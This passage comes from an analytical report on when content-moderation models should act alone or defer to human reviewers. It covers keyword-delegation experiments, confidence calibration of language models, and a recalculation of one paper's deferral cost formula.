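| Local explanations | The same, with highlights on the words behind each toxic prediction |
| Global explanations | The same, plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often |

Participants could search for any word, browse the comments that contained it and add it to their list, which needed at least ten words. In the manual condition, each word worked like an AutoModerator rule. In the other conditions, the rule applied only to comments the model predicted were toxic. Nobody saw the correct labels or the model's precision.

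On top of their base pay, participants earned $0.10 for every 100 toxic comments reported through their words and lost $0.10 for every 100 harmless ones, with a maximum bonus of $2. This reward favoured words that were both precise and common. The instructions also encouraged participants to choose a varied set of words.

Lai and colleagues measured precision in two ways. Let *R* be the set of words a participant chose. For each word *r*, let *n*(*r*) be the number of reported comments that contain it and *h*(*r*) the number of these that are toxic. Then

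average precision = (1/|*R*|) × Σ *h*(*r*) / *n*(*r*),

where |*R*| is the number of words and the sum runs over all of them. The other measure pools the comments that contain any of the words and counts each comment once:

union precision = *h*(any word in *R*) / *n*(any word in *R*).

Under delegation, *n* counts only comments that the model predicts are toxic. Under manual rules, it counts every comment with the word.

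The two measures can differ a lot. In an invented example, one word leads to 10 reported comments, nine of them toxic, and another leads to 1,000 different reported comments, 600 of them toxic. Average precision is 75%, but union precision is 609/1,010, or about 60%. Union precision gives a moderator a better estimate of what share of the reports will be correct, because common words produce most of them.

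### Results on Wikipedia and Reddit

Delegation was more precise than the model alone on both collections and by both measures (p < 0.001). The participants weren't moderators and had never seen the correct labels, so this is decent evidence that people can find regions where a model performs better than its average.

The comparison with manual rules is less favourable.

| Delegation compared with manual rules | Wikipedia | Reddit |
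|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Higher | No detectable difference |
| Union precision | Higher | No gain; lower with global explanations |
| Reward | Higher | No gain; lower with global explanations |

Delegation achieved complementary performance on Wikipedia, but on Reddit people could do just as well with an ordinary keyword list. These results fit poorly with the argument from distribution shift, because delegation helped more when the model had trained on the same kind of comments than when it had not.

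The arithmetic in the earlier example suggests why. Delegation improves on a keyword rule only if the model is good at separating harmful from harmless uses of the same word. The model was worse at this on Reddit, where several obvious keywords were already precise without it. Lai and colleagues caution that the two collections differ not only in their distance from the training data, but also in how well the model performs and how people use swear words. With only two collections, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

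I therefore expect delegation to be most useful when a model is fairly good overall but weaker on some kinds of content that people can recognise. People don't need to choose regions for a model that is nearly always right, and there may be none worth using for a very poor one.

### How explanations affected the rules

Participants who had the list of the model's most common words wrote rules faster than those who saw only predictions. The predictions-only group spent the most time searching and comparing comments. Participants with the list tended to copy words from it, and they submitted an average of 12.3 words, compared with 10.6 in the manual condition.

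On Reddit, copying from the list was risky because only six of its 15 words had higher precision than the model alone. Participants with global explanations had lower union precision than those with manual rules (p = 0.004) or with predictions alone (p = 0.028). Their average precision was not detectably lower, probably because the words that lowered union precision were common, and common words affect it most.

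Lai and colleagues suggest that one common swear word on the list may be a cause. The word was precise on Wikipedia, but Reddit users often used it harmlessly too. The figures don't fully support this explanation. About 59% of Reddit participants chose the word whether they saw global explanations or only predictions, yet the predictions-only group did better. More likely, the list led people to choose several imprecise words.

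The list showed how often the model relied on each word, and participants may have taken this as a sign of reliability. Highlighting words within individual comments seemed to influence their choices less. A moderation tool could instead rank the listed words by estimated precision, or show people some of the model's probable mistakes before they add a word. Lai and colleagues suggest both kinds of remedy but didn't test them in the experiment.

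Participants also couldn't tell how well they had done. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that their rules significantly improved the model's accuracy was 3.73, with no detectable difference between Wikipedia and Reddit. A platform should therefore test a region even when a moderator is confident in it.

Part of the problem may have been that participants spent only about a minute on each word, choosing about ten words in roughly ten minutes. If someone reads ten flagged comments containing a word and agrees with all ten decisions, the true precision could still plausibly be as low as 74% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). If they agree with 20 out of 20, the limit rises to 86%. To be reasonably sure that precision is above 95%, a moderator would have to read 59 randomly chosen flagged comments and find no mistakes. Checking ten words this way would mean reading 590 comments,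 which a forum's volunteers could manage if they had much longer than ten minutes.

### Comparisons the experiment did not make

None of the conditions raised the model's threshold until it covered as few comments as the keywords did. That comparison matters because either method can raise precision by acting on fewer comments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model flags 1,000 comments with 60% precision, and a participant's keywords keep 300 of them with 75% precision. If the 300 highest-scoring comments have 80% precision, a higher threshold would work better than the keywords, and nobody would have to choose any. This is less likely on Reddit, given the poor precision at 0.93. On Wikipedia, where the scores were more trustworthy, a higher threshold might have done as well as the participants' rules or better.

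The experiment also ignored comments outside the chosen regions. Lai and colleagues defend this by arguing that AutoModerator does the same and that volunteer moderators have little time. But as a result, neither precision measure counts missed toxic comments. The reward counts them indirectly, since they earn nothing, but it gives them the same weight as wrongful removals.

The invented model from the report's first table flagged 180 harmful and 120 harmless comments out of 10,000 and missed 70 harmful ones. Suppose a trustworthy region contains 100 of the flagged comments, 90 of them harmful. As before, the loss is 1 for a wrongful removal, 4 for a missed harm and 0.3 for a review, and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

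| Policy | Wrongful removals | Missed harms | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model removes everything it flags | 120 | 70 | 0 | 400 |
| Model acts in the region; other comments stay up | 10 | 160 | 0 | 650 |
| Model acts in the region; reviewers check its other flags | 10 | 70 | 200 | 350 |
| Reviewers check everything it flags | 0 | 70 | 300 | 370 |

Restricting the model to the region raises its precision from 60% to 90%, but if the comments outside the region stay up, the total cost rises by more than half. If each type of error costs 1, the same restriction lowers the total cost from 190 to 170. A platform with unequal costs therefore can't determine from the experiment whether delegation is worthwhile. Much of the benefit comes from how the platform handles comments outside the region, and in this example the best policy combines a region with review.

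The comparison between people and model might also turn out differently with real moderators, who know which words their members use as jokes and often have years of past decisions to search. They might choose better regions than the crowdworkers, but their manual rules would probably be better too. They would also write more than ten rules. The most common and precise words tend to come first, so each extra rule may add less coverage and need more care.

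Another reason to be careful is that the classifier used BERT, the language model that Kivlichan and colleagues also tested, and current models may handle swearing and context much better. Regions become unnecessary if current models are equally good on every kind of comment, but they could be as useful as before if the models are better on average and still uneven, for instance across languages. A new experiment would need a current model, a threshold with the same coverage, and moderators working on their own community's posts.

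### Learning regions from data

Later research has mostly changed how people and models find regions, and has not repeated this experiment. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used software to look for regions, partly because of the researchers' earlier study of people working with a simulated model whose strengths and weaknesses the researchers knew. In that study, only half of the participants described the regions accurately after seeing examples, and those who did made significantly better decisions. This supports people's ability to find regions less strongly than Lai and colleagues' results do, though the participants had to describe a pattern in the data rather than just pick words.

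The software starts with items whose correct answers are known, people's decisions on them, and a record of when those people relied on the model. It converts each item into a point in space, with similar items close together, and looks for clusters where people would make fewer mistakes if they always followed the model or always ignored it. A language model then describes each cluster in words. The software finds an item outside the cluster that fits the description well and one inside that fits it badly, and asks the language model for a better description. In one example, the highways in a cluster had little traffic, but the description mentioned only "highways at night". It became more precise after the software found a picture of a busy city street at night.

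They then taught these rules to people who had to decide whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. People working with the model were 5.2% more accurate with the training than without it. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same kind of training had no effect, and showing the recommendations without training made people less accurate. In both tests, a person made every decision and could ignore the rules, so the results are about rules given as advice. A platform that applied the regions automatically would not need people to remember or follow them.

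Regions that reduce mistakes may still bear little resemblance to the real pattern of strengths and weaknesses. In a separate test, the researchers planted known regions in the data and checked whether the software could recover them. Its scores on three datasets ranged from 0.02 to 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. A plausible description of the regions could therefore give moderators too much confidence in them.

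The method also needs correct labels, which Lai and colleagues tried to work without. A platform could combine the two approaches by having software propose regions from old moderation decisions and having moderators check each region on a fresh random sample of posts. Old decisions will help least with kinds of posts that moderators never reviewed.

### Switching agents off in a quiz tournament

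A more recent experiment tested how well skilled participants with something at stake decide in advance whether a model should act. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The players formed nine teams, and each team played with two agents. On some questions, any player or agent could interrupt to answer before the question ended. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost the team 5 points and barred the whole team from answering.

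Teams could mute an agent before a question, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. They had to decide without knowing what the agent would answer, as moderators do when they choose a region. One agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and the team muted it at once.

An agent that is right two-thirds of the time earns an average of 5 points per interruption under these rules, so a team should mute it only if the human players would earn more than that on the same questions. Learning to defer relies on the same comparison, but here people make it once for many future questions.

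Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. The teams captured 79% of the gain available to an ideal player who knew all the questions and answers in advance. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too much. Teams muted agents more on topics where they did badly, such as music, and let them answer questions on literature and military history.

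Their timing was much worse. Only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost points. When teams muted too early, they were early by an average of 9.8 questions in a 20-question game. Like these teams, a moderation team may be slow to withdraw a region because it has to see some mistakes first.

The estimate of the teams' gains is somewhat uncertain because nobody knows whether a human player would have answered a question that an agent interrupted wrongly. The players also learned the correct answer within seconds, whereas a moderator may learn about a wrongful removal weeks later or not at all. Muting applied to every topic, so a team that wanted an agent's help with literature had to accept its answers on music if both came up in the same game. Gor and colleagues recommend controls for each topic or level of difficulty, which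 would be much closer to conditional delegation.

### Conditions written in ordinary language

Keywords are a crude way to describe a region. A moderator may want the model to act on "insults aimed at another member" but not on "jokes about the club's owner", and no list of words separates these well. With a language model, the moderator can write such conditions in sentences.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for people to build a comment filter. Thirty-seven non-programmers first labelled 100 YouTube comments each according to their own preferences. They then had 15 minutes each to build a filter by labelling examples, by writing keyword rules and by describing unwanted comments to a language model. The written descriptions generally performed best. They were about as precise as the other methods but caught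 more of the comments the person wanted removed.

Participants found keyword rules easiest when they wanted to filter a specific topic or event, and labelling easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't describe it. They found it hard to improve a filter with any of the three methods. With written descriptions, precision and recall often stopped improving within the first five minutes. Some participants responded by adding examples the model had got wrong, and others wrote descriptions that looked like keyword rules.

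Precision would probably be lower on an ordinary comment section, because the researchers chose comments so that about half would be toxic by an automatic measure. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments. As an invented example, suppose a filter removes 70% of unwanted comments and 10% of the others. By the formula in the first section, its precision is 79% when 35% of comments are unwanted, but only 15% when 2.5% are. Someone who tests a filter on a collection like this could delegate far too much to it.

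In *Promptimizer* (2025), Wang, Yurechko and Zhang tried to make such filters easier to improve. Each filter has a general description, a list of things to catch, a list of exceptions and four examples. The system groups the filter's mistakes into patterns, the user chooses which ones matter, and the system proposes small changes to the wording. All 16 participants in a lab experiment preferred this to a fully automatic method, and the filters performed about as well as those made automatically. Ten YouTube creators then used a tool based on the system for three weeks. All ten built working filters, and six kept using the tool or were interested in doing so.

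These filters describe which comments a person wants to catch. A delegation rule must also specify where the model can be trusted to catch them without supervision. For example, a creator might want to filter all personal attacks but let the model delete only those about appearance, where it has proved reliable, and review the rest personally. Neither study asked people to judge where the model was reliable, so they provide evidence about whether people can express conditions but not about whether they can choose reliable ones.

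The model would also have to follow the condition. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should act, ask or refuse, ten models applied explicitly stated rules with a balanced accuracy of 97.3% to 100%. They did worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. A condition such as "remove obvious abuse" is vague, so a moderator would do better to give examples of content that meets it and content that doesn't.

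Even a few mistakes about which comments fall inside the region can matter if most flagged comments lie outside it. Suppose a model flags 1,000 comments (all figures are invented). It is right about 95% of the 200 inside the region and 50% of the 800 outside. If the system correctly identifies whether a comment is inside the region 95% of the time in each group, it acts on 190 comments from inside and 40 from outside. Precision drops from 95% to about 87%. A simple condition such as a keyword has the advantage that the system can check it exactly.

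### Checking a region after deployment

A region can stop being trustworthy even if nobody changes the rule. If members start using a listed word jokingly, a smaller share of the comments containing it will be harmful, so precision will fall even if the model is as good as before at telling harmful uses from jokes. If the jokes also confuse the model, precision will fall further.

People can avoid a keyword by changing its spelling, which lowers coverage. The misspelled insults then go wherever the platform sends comments outside the region. If reviewers see them, they can add the new spelling. If those comments stay up without review, the rule will seem as precise as ever while missing more and more abuse.

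Changing the model can also invalidate a region, because moderators chose the region by looking at the old model's decisions. A new model may be more accurate overall but less accurate on comments containing one listed word. The platform should run the new model on saved comments from each region and have someone check a sample of the decisions that changed. This takes less work than starting again, because the earlier check still applies where both models make the same decision, as long as the comments in the region haven't changed.

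Routine checks need to cover both removed comments and those left up. A random sample of removals from each region would show whether precision had fallen. A sample of comments the model left up would show how much harm it misses inside and outside the regions. Complaints alone are a poor substitute, because some people whose comments are removed will leave the forum without complaining.

Lai and colleagues warn that moderators can also build their own prejudices into the regions. A moderator who considers a dialect word inherently abusive may agree with all of the model's removals. A second moderator who uses the dialect could check the same sample without seeing the first one's answers. If they disagree about many comments, the word shouldn't go on the list until the community has decided what its rule means.

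## When a language model should defer to a reviewer

A language model returns text instead of the score that a classifier built for moderation returns, so a platform needs a way to measure doubt before it can defer the model's uncertain decisions to a reviewer. It can use the probabilities behind the model's answer, prompt the model to rate its confidence, or allow "can't decide" as an answer.

### Signals from a single answer

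A language model writes in short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the platform asks for a single digit, it can use the probabilities of the permitted digits as scores. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for "inconclusive evidence" and 3 for "inconclusive definition".

Suppose a model asked whether the referee comment breaks the rules gives "yes" a probability of 0.62, "no" 0.30 and the two inconclusive answers 0.05 and 0.03 (invented figures). There are three common ways to summarise its confidence:

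- the highest probability, 0.62
- the margin between the top two, 0.32
- the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 1.32 bits, or about as much uncertainty as a choice between 2.5 equally likely answers

When nearly all the probability falls on "yes" and "no", the three measures rank items in almost the same order. This is probably why they performed so similarly in Bachar and colleagues' tests.

None of these measures necessarily equals the probability that the answer is right. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some models trained to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few items as abusive. Others, which had also learned from people's ratings of their answers, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. A platform using a model that labels too many items as abusive may need to send reviewers more of the model's "yes" answers than its "no" answers at the same confidence.

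Token probabilities are available only if the model's provider supplies them, but a platform can ask any model to state its confidence. Bachar and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 and a band from "very low" to "very high". Earlier studies they cite found that stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and changes with the wording of the prompt. A talk about DoorDash's moderation system, published by InfoQ, still advises asking a language model for a score instead of a yes or no, so that the platform can take graduated action.

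Another option, discussed in the section on congested queues, is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. This takes more computation than asking once.

### When the evidence or the policy is unclear

A confidence score doesn't show why the model is unsure. If the referee comment replies to a message the model hasn't seen, the platform can retrieve the thread or send the comment to a reviewer who can. If the rules don't make clear whether a vague wish for someone to be "taught a lesson" counts as a threat, more context may not help. Someone has to decide what the rule means, and that decision should apply to later comments too.

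Bachar and colleagues recommend sending cases that the model marks as having too little evidence to senior reviewers, and using those it marks as having unclear definitions to update the policy or retrain the model. These answers made up under 5% of the data. They helped predict the model's mistakes, but the experiments did not test whether the model gave the right reason for its uncertainty. A moderation team could check this by having reviewers record what they needed to decide each case.

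A model can also answer "policy unclear" for a reason outside the policy. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a platform's instructions rank below those of the model's developer. A clear rule might therefore conflict with one of the developer's instructions. Neumann and colleagues also worry that communities will start wording their rules to suit the model. If a football forum's moderators receive the unclear cases, they should agree on the rule among themselves before rewriting the prompt.

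### A second model that predicts mistakes

Bachar and colleagues combined these signals by training a second model to predict whether the language model's answer was right. They used ridge regression, which adds up weighted signals and penalises large weights so that closely related signals don't distort the result. They converted its output into a probability that the answer was right and deferred items when that probability fell below a threshold. When the language model gave an inconclusive answer, they asked again, allowing only "yes" or "no", and then judged whether that answer was right.

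Unlike the jointly trained systems in an earlier section, this one learns only about the model's errors and doesn't estimate whether a reviewer would do better. It also needs items with known correct labels.

The researchers tested nine language models on two datasets. One contained 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The researchers treated each pairing of a text and a label as a separate decision. The other contained 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for violent death or conflict, for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and for children's content. There are no text results for Llama 3.2 11B, because its answers were too hard to parse, or for Qwen3-32B, because it needed too much computing power.

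The table compares the second model with the best of the three probability measures. Each figure is an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It doesn't depend on a threshold or on any assumption about how serious each kind of error is.

| Language model | Texts: best measure | Texts: second model | Videos: best measure | Videos: second model |
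|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.748 | 0.747 |
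| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On the texts, the second model ranked answers better for all seven language models, though the gain for GPT-4o was negligible. On the videos, it helped with three of the nine models and made little difference for most of the others, but it did clearly worse than a single measure for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The video task had only about 800 training examples, compared with 3,500 for the texts, which may explain part of the difference.

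Bachar and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This raised the model's confidence and worsened its calibration, so they left it out of their results and gave no figures for the effect. A plausible reason is that once the model has written an argument for removing a comment, "yes" is the natural next token whether or not the argument is sound. The probability of "yes" would then mostly measure whether the answer fits the argument.

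### A cost formula that counts caught errors twice

For GPT-4o mini on the texts, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the second model, compared with $132 for the best single measure and $127 for trusting every answer. On the videos, the reported cost for GPT-4o mini fell from $37 to $22. They report no saving over the best single measure for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.2 11B on the videos.

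These figures depend on a formula that appears to count part of the benefit twice. If *m* is the cost of an uncaught error and *v* the cost of a review, the formula is

cost = *m* × (errors not deferred) + (*v* − *m*) × (errors deferred) + *v* × (correct answers deferred).

The formula subtracts *m* twice for each error a reviewer catches, once when the error drops out of the first term and again in the second term. It mixes the total a platform pays for errors and reviews with the amount it saves compared with trusting every answer. If a perfect second model deferred exactly the 150 errors in the text test, the formula would give a total cost of about −$46, although the platform would pay $81 for the reviews.

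Charging for each uncaught error and each review once gives

cost = *m* × (errors not deferred) + *v* × (all answers deferred).

The recalculation below is this report's own estimate from the paper's published tables. It assumes 150 errors, reviewers who are always right, and a review cost of 0.64 times the cost of an error, the ratio Bachar and colleagues give. The 150 errors would cost $127 if uncaught, so each costs about $0.85 and a review costs about $0.54.

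The published scores are enough to calculate how many errors the second model caught. For GPT-4o mini, the second model's F1 score was 94.14% for correct answers, and its F1 scores for correct answers and errors averaged 82.31%, so its F1 score for errors was 70.48%. This score is twice the number of errors caught, divided by the number of deferred answers plus the number of errors. With 148 deferred answers and 150 errors, the second model caught 105 errors and missed 45. These counts match the published scores exactly if the test contained 900 answers.

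The 45 missed errors cost $38 and the 148 reviews cost $80, about $118 in total. This is 7% less than the cost of trusting every answer, whereas the reported figures imply a saving of 70%. The published tables also allow this calculation for four other models on the texts.

| Language model | Answers deferred | Errors caught | Reported cost | Recalculated cost | Recalculated cost, best single measure |
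|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 148 | 105 | $38 | $118 | $207 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 162 | 108 | $41 | $123 | $160 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 212 | 123 | $45 | $138 | $160 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 238 | 119 | $69 | $155 | $183 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 227 | 111 | $77 | $156 | $199 |

The second model still costs less than a single measure in every row, so it still beats simple confidence thresholds. But it costs less than trusting every answer ($127) in only the first two rows. The reported costs also fit better if a review costs about 0.71 times as much as an error, rather than the stated 0.64. At 0.71, GPT-4o mini only breaks even and the other four models lose money. On the videos, the same calculation is possible for five of the nine models, and all five cost more with review ($46 to $62) than without it ($42).

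Deferral saves so little here because a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, so it is worthwhile only if the answer has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. Bachar and colleagues' formula counts the benefit of deferral twice, which makes deferral appear worthwhile above 32%. They used this formula to choose the threshold, so they may have deferred too much. A threshold chosen with the corrected formula could save more than this table shows.

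The second model could also be much more useful to a platform with different costs. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on business lost when customers leave, and assigned the same cost to wrongful removals and missed harms. Suppose instead that every error were a missed harm, with the invented costs used earlier of 0.3 for a review and 4 for a missed harm. A review would then cost 0.075 times as much as an error, and GPT-4o mini's cost would fall from $127 to about $48. A simple threshold on the margin would do almost as well, at $49, because extra reviews would be cheap.

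Bachar and colleagues say that their conclusions hold for review costs between 0.4 and 0.9 times the cost of an error, but the table meant to show this has a problem. If the same answers are deferred, their formula must give a higher cost as reviews become more expensive. For GPT-4o mini, the published values instead fall from 78 to 38 and then rise to 178.

### Rebalanced test sets

The share of errors in the tests also matters. Bachar and colleagues fixed the number of errors at 150 for the texts and 45 for the videos to compare language models fairly, so about one in six answers in the text test was wrong, whatever the model's usual error rate.

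In that test, the second model deferred 70% of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers and about 6% of its correct ones. If it did the same with 3,000 answers on a platform where only 5% were wrong, it would defer 105 of the 150 wrong answers and about 163 of the 2,850 correct ones. The total cost would be about $184, compared with $127 for trusting every answer. With this threshold and these costs, deferral would save money only if the language model were wrong more than about 13% of the time.

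The researchers also removed some correct answers whose signals closely resembled those of wrong answers, a common way to clean up training data. They describe this step before splitting the data into training and test sets. If they did it in that order, the test set lacked some of the correct answers that are hardest to tell from mistakes, and the second model would defer unnecessarily more often in practice than in the test.

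### Whether high confidence is safe to automate

Many platforms would start with a simpler rule and automate only decisions above a confidence threshold. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this rule with two models, Jev and Laya. Like language models, both accept written rules and examples, but instead of generating text they choose from a list of answers and return a confidence value with each choice.

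The table shows what happens if a platform automates Jev's decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8 and defers the rest. The last column is calculated from the other three. On PluRule (a collection of Reddit comments) and HateModerate (which uses Facebook's hate-speech policy), Jev had to identify which rule, if any, a post broke. The other tests required only a choice between two labels. In every test, Jev's input also included past decisions on similar posts.

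| Test | Accuracy on all posts | Share automated | Accuracy on automated posts | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModerationBench (Bluesky posts) | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% | 67% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% | 59% |
| PluRule, six large communities | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% | 53% |
| HateModerate | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% | 37% |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% | 58% |
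| PluRule, test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 44% |

In every test, Jev is right more often when it is more confident. If reviewers checked 28% of the Bluesky posts and judged 90% of those correctly, overall accuracy would be about 93%. But a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a different accuracy in each test. On the PluRule test set, almost a third of the automated decisions would be wrong, so a platform can't take a cut-off that works for one set of rules and apply it to another.

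Laya's confidence was much less useful. Laya was right on 66.0% of all the Bluesky posts but on only 63.4% of those where its confidence was at least 0.8, so deferring its low-confidence decisions to a reviewer would have made the decisions it still made itself slightly less accurate.

Seeing past decisions made Jev's confidence more informative. In a separate test on six large Reddit communities, Jev's average confidence was 12.2 percentage points higher than its accuracy when it saw only the written rules. Adding five similar past decisions cut this gap to 5.4 points. The share of decisions with confidence above 0.8 rose from 34.4% to 46.6%, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 81.2%. Mazzoni and Failla warn that past decisions can also carry old inconsistencies and biases into new ones. A model could then repeat earlier reviewers' mistakes with high confidence.

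### Deferring when two versions get different actions

A platform can also test a decision by rewording the post. If a model allows a comment in English but flags it when it is written in a mix of English and Tamil, at least one decision is wrong. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested a rule that defers such comments to a reviewer.

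Researchers fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT to detect hate speech in English. They used 738 English examples to set two thresholds that determined whether the system would allow, flag or defer each post. They then ran it with the same thresholds on 3,017 other English examples and on machine-generated versions that mixed in Tamil.

About 27% of the posts received a different action in the mixed version. For example, the harmless statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group went from allowed to flagged. The table compares ways of handling the mixed posts. The confidence rule defers a post when the model's highest class probability is below 0.965.

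| Posts and rule | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two thresholds | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Mixed, confidence rule | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed, disagreement rule | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

The disagreement rule let through fewer hateful posts and needed fewer reviews than the confidence rule, but it wrongly flagged more harmless posts. Which rule is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as in the earlier section on thresholds. The disagreement rule can't catch a mistake the model makes on both versions.

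The experiment gave the disagreement rule an advantage that a platform wouldn't have, because the researchers already had the original English version of every mixed post. A platform would have to translate each post first, which could soften an insult or lose a joke, and pay for both the translation and a second decision. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not measure these costs. They also removed about a quarter of the generated examples, so the remaining ones may be cleaner than real posts.

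The rule also affects users unequally. Under the ordinary thresholds, the system in this test deferred 36% of mixed-language posts but only 14% of English ones. If deferred posts stay hidden until review, people who mix languages will wait more often for their posts to appear. Training the detector on mixed-language posts might reduce disagreements, which would be better than repeatedly asking reviewers to resolve them.

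### Evidence for newer models

Newer releases have superseded all nine language models that Bachar and colleagues tested. Mazzoni and Failla report only accuracy for the more recent GPT-5.2, which has also been superseded. GPT-5.2 reached at most 57.7% on the PluRule test set, where always answering that a post broke no rule would score 50%. No published tests yet seem to cover confidence-based deferral in moderation with current general-purpose models.

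Many newer models reason by default before they answer. If this reasoning affects them the way chain-of-thought prompting affected older models, the probabilities of their final answers may be a poor guide to when they are wrong. A platform could use its own posts to compare how well those probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and agreement between its answers to reworded prompts predict errors.

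A more accurate model also makes fewer mistakes for a second model to learn from. If a language model is wrong about 5% of posts, a random sample of 1,000 labelled posts will contain about 50 mistakes. A second model trained on one language model's signals may not detect the errors of its replacement, so a platform that changes its language model every few months would have to collect new mistakes each time.
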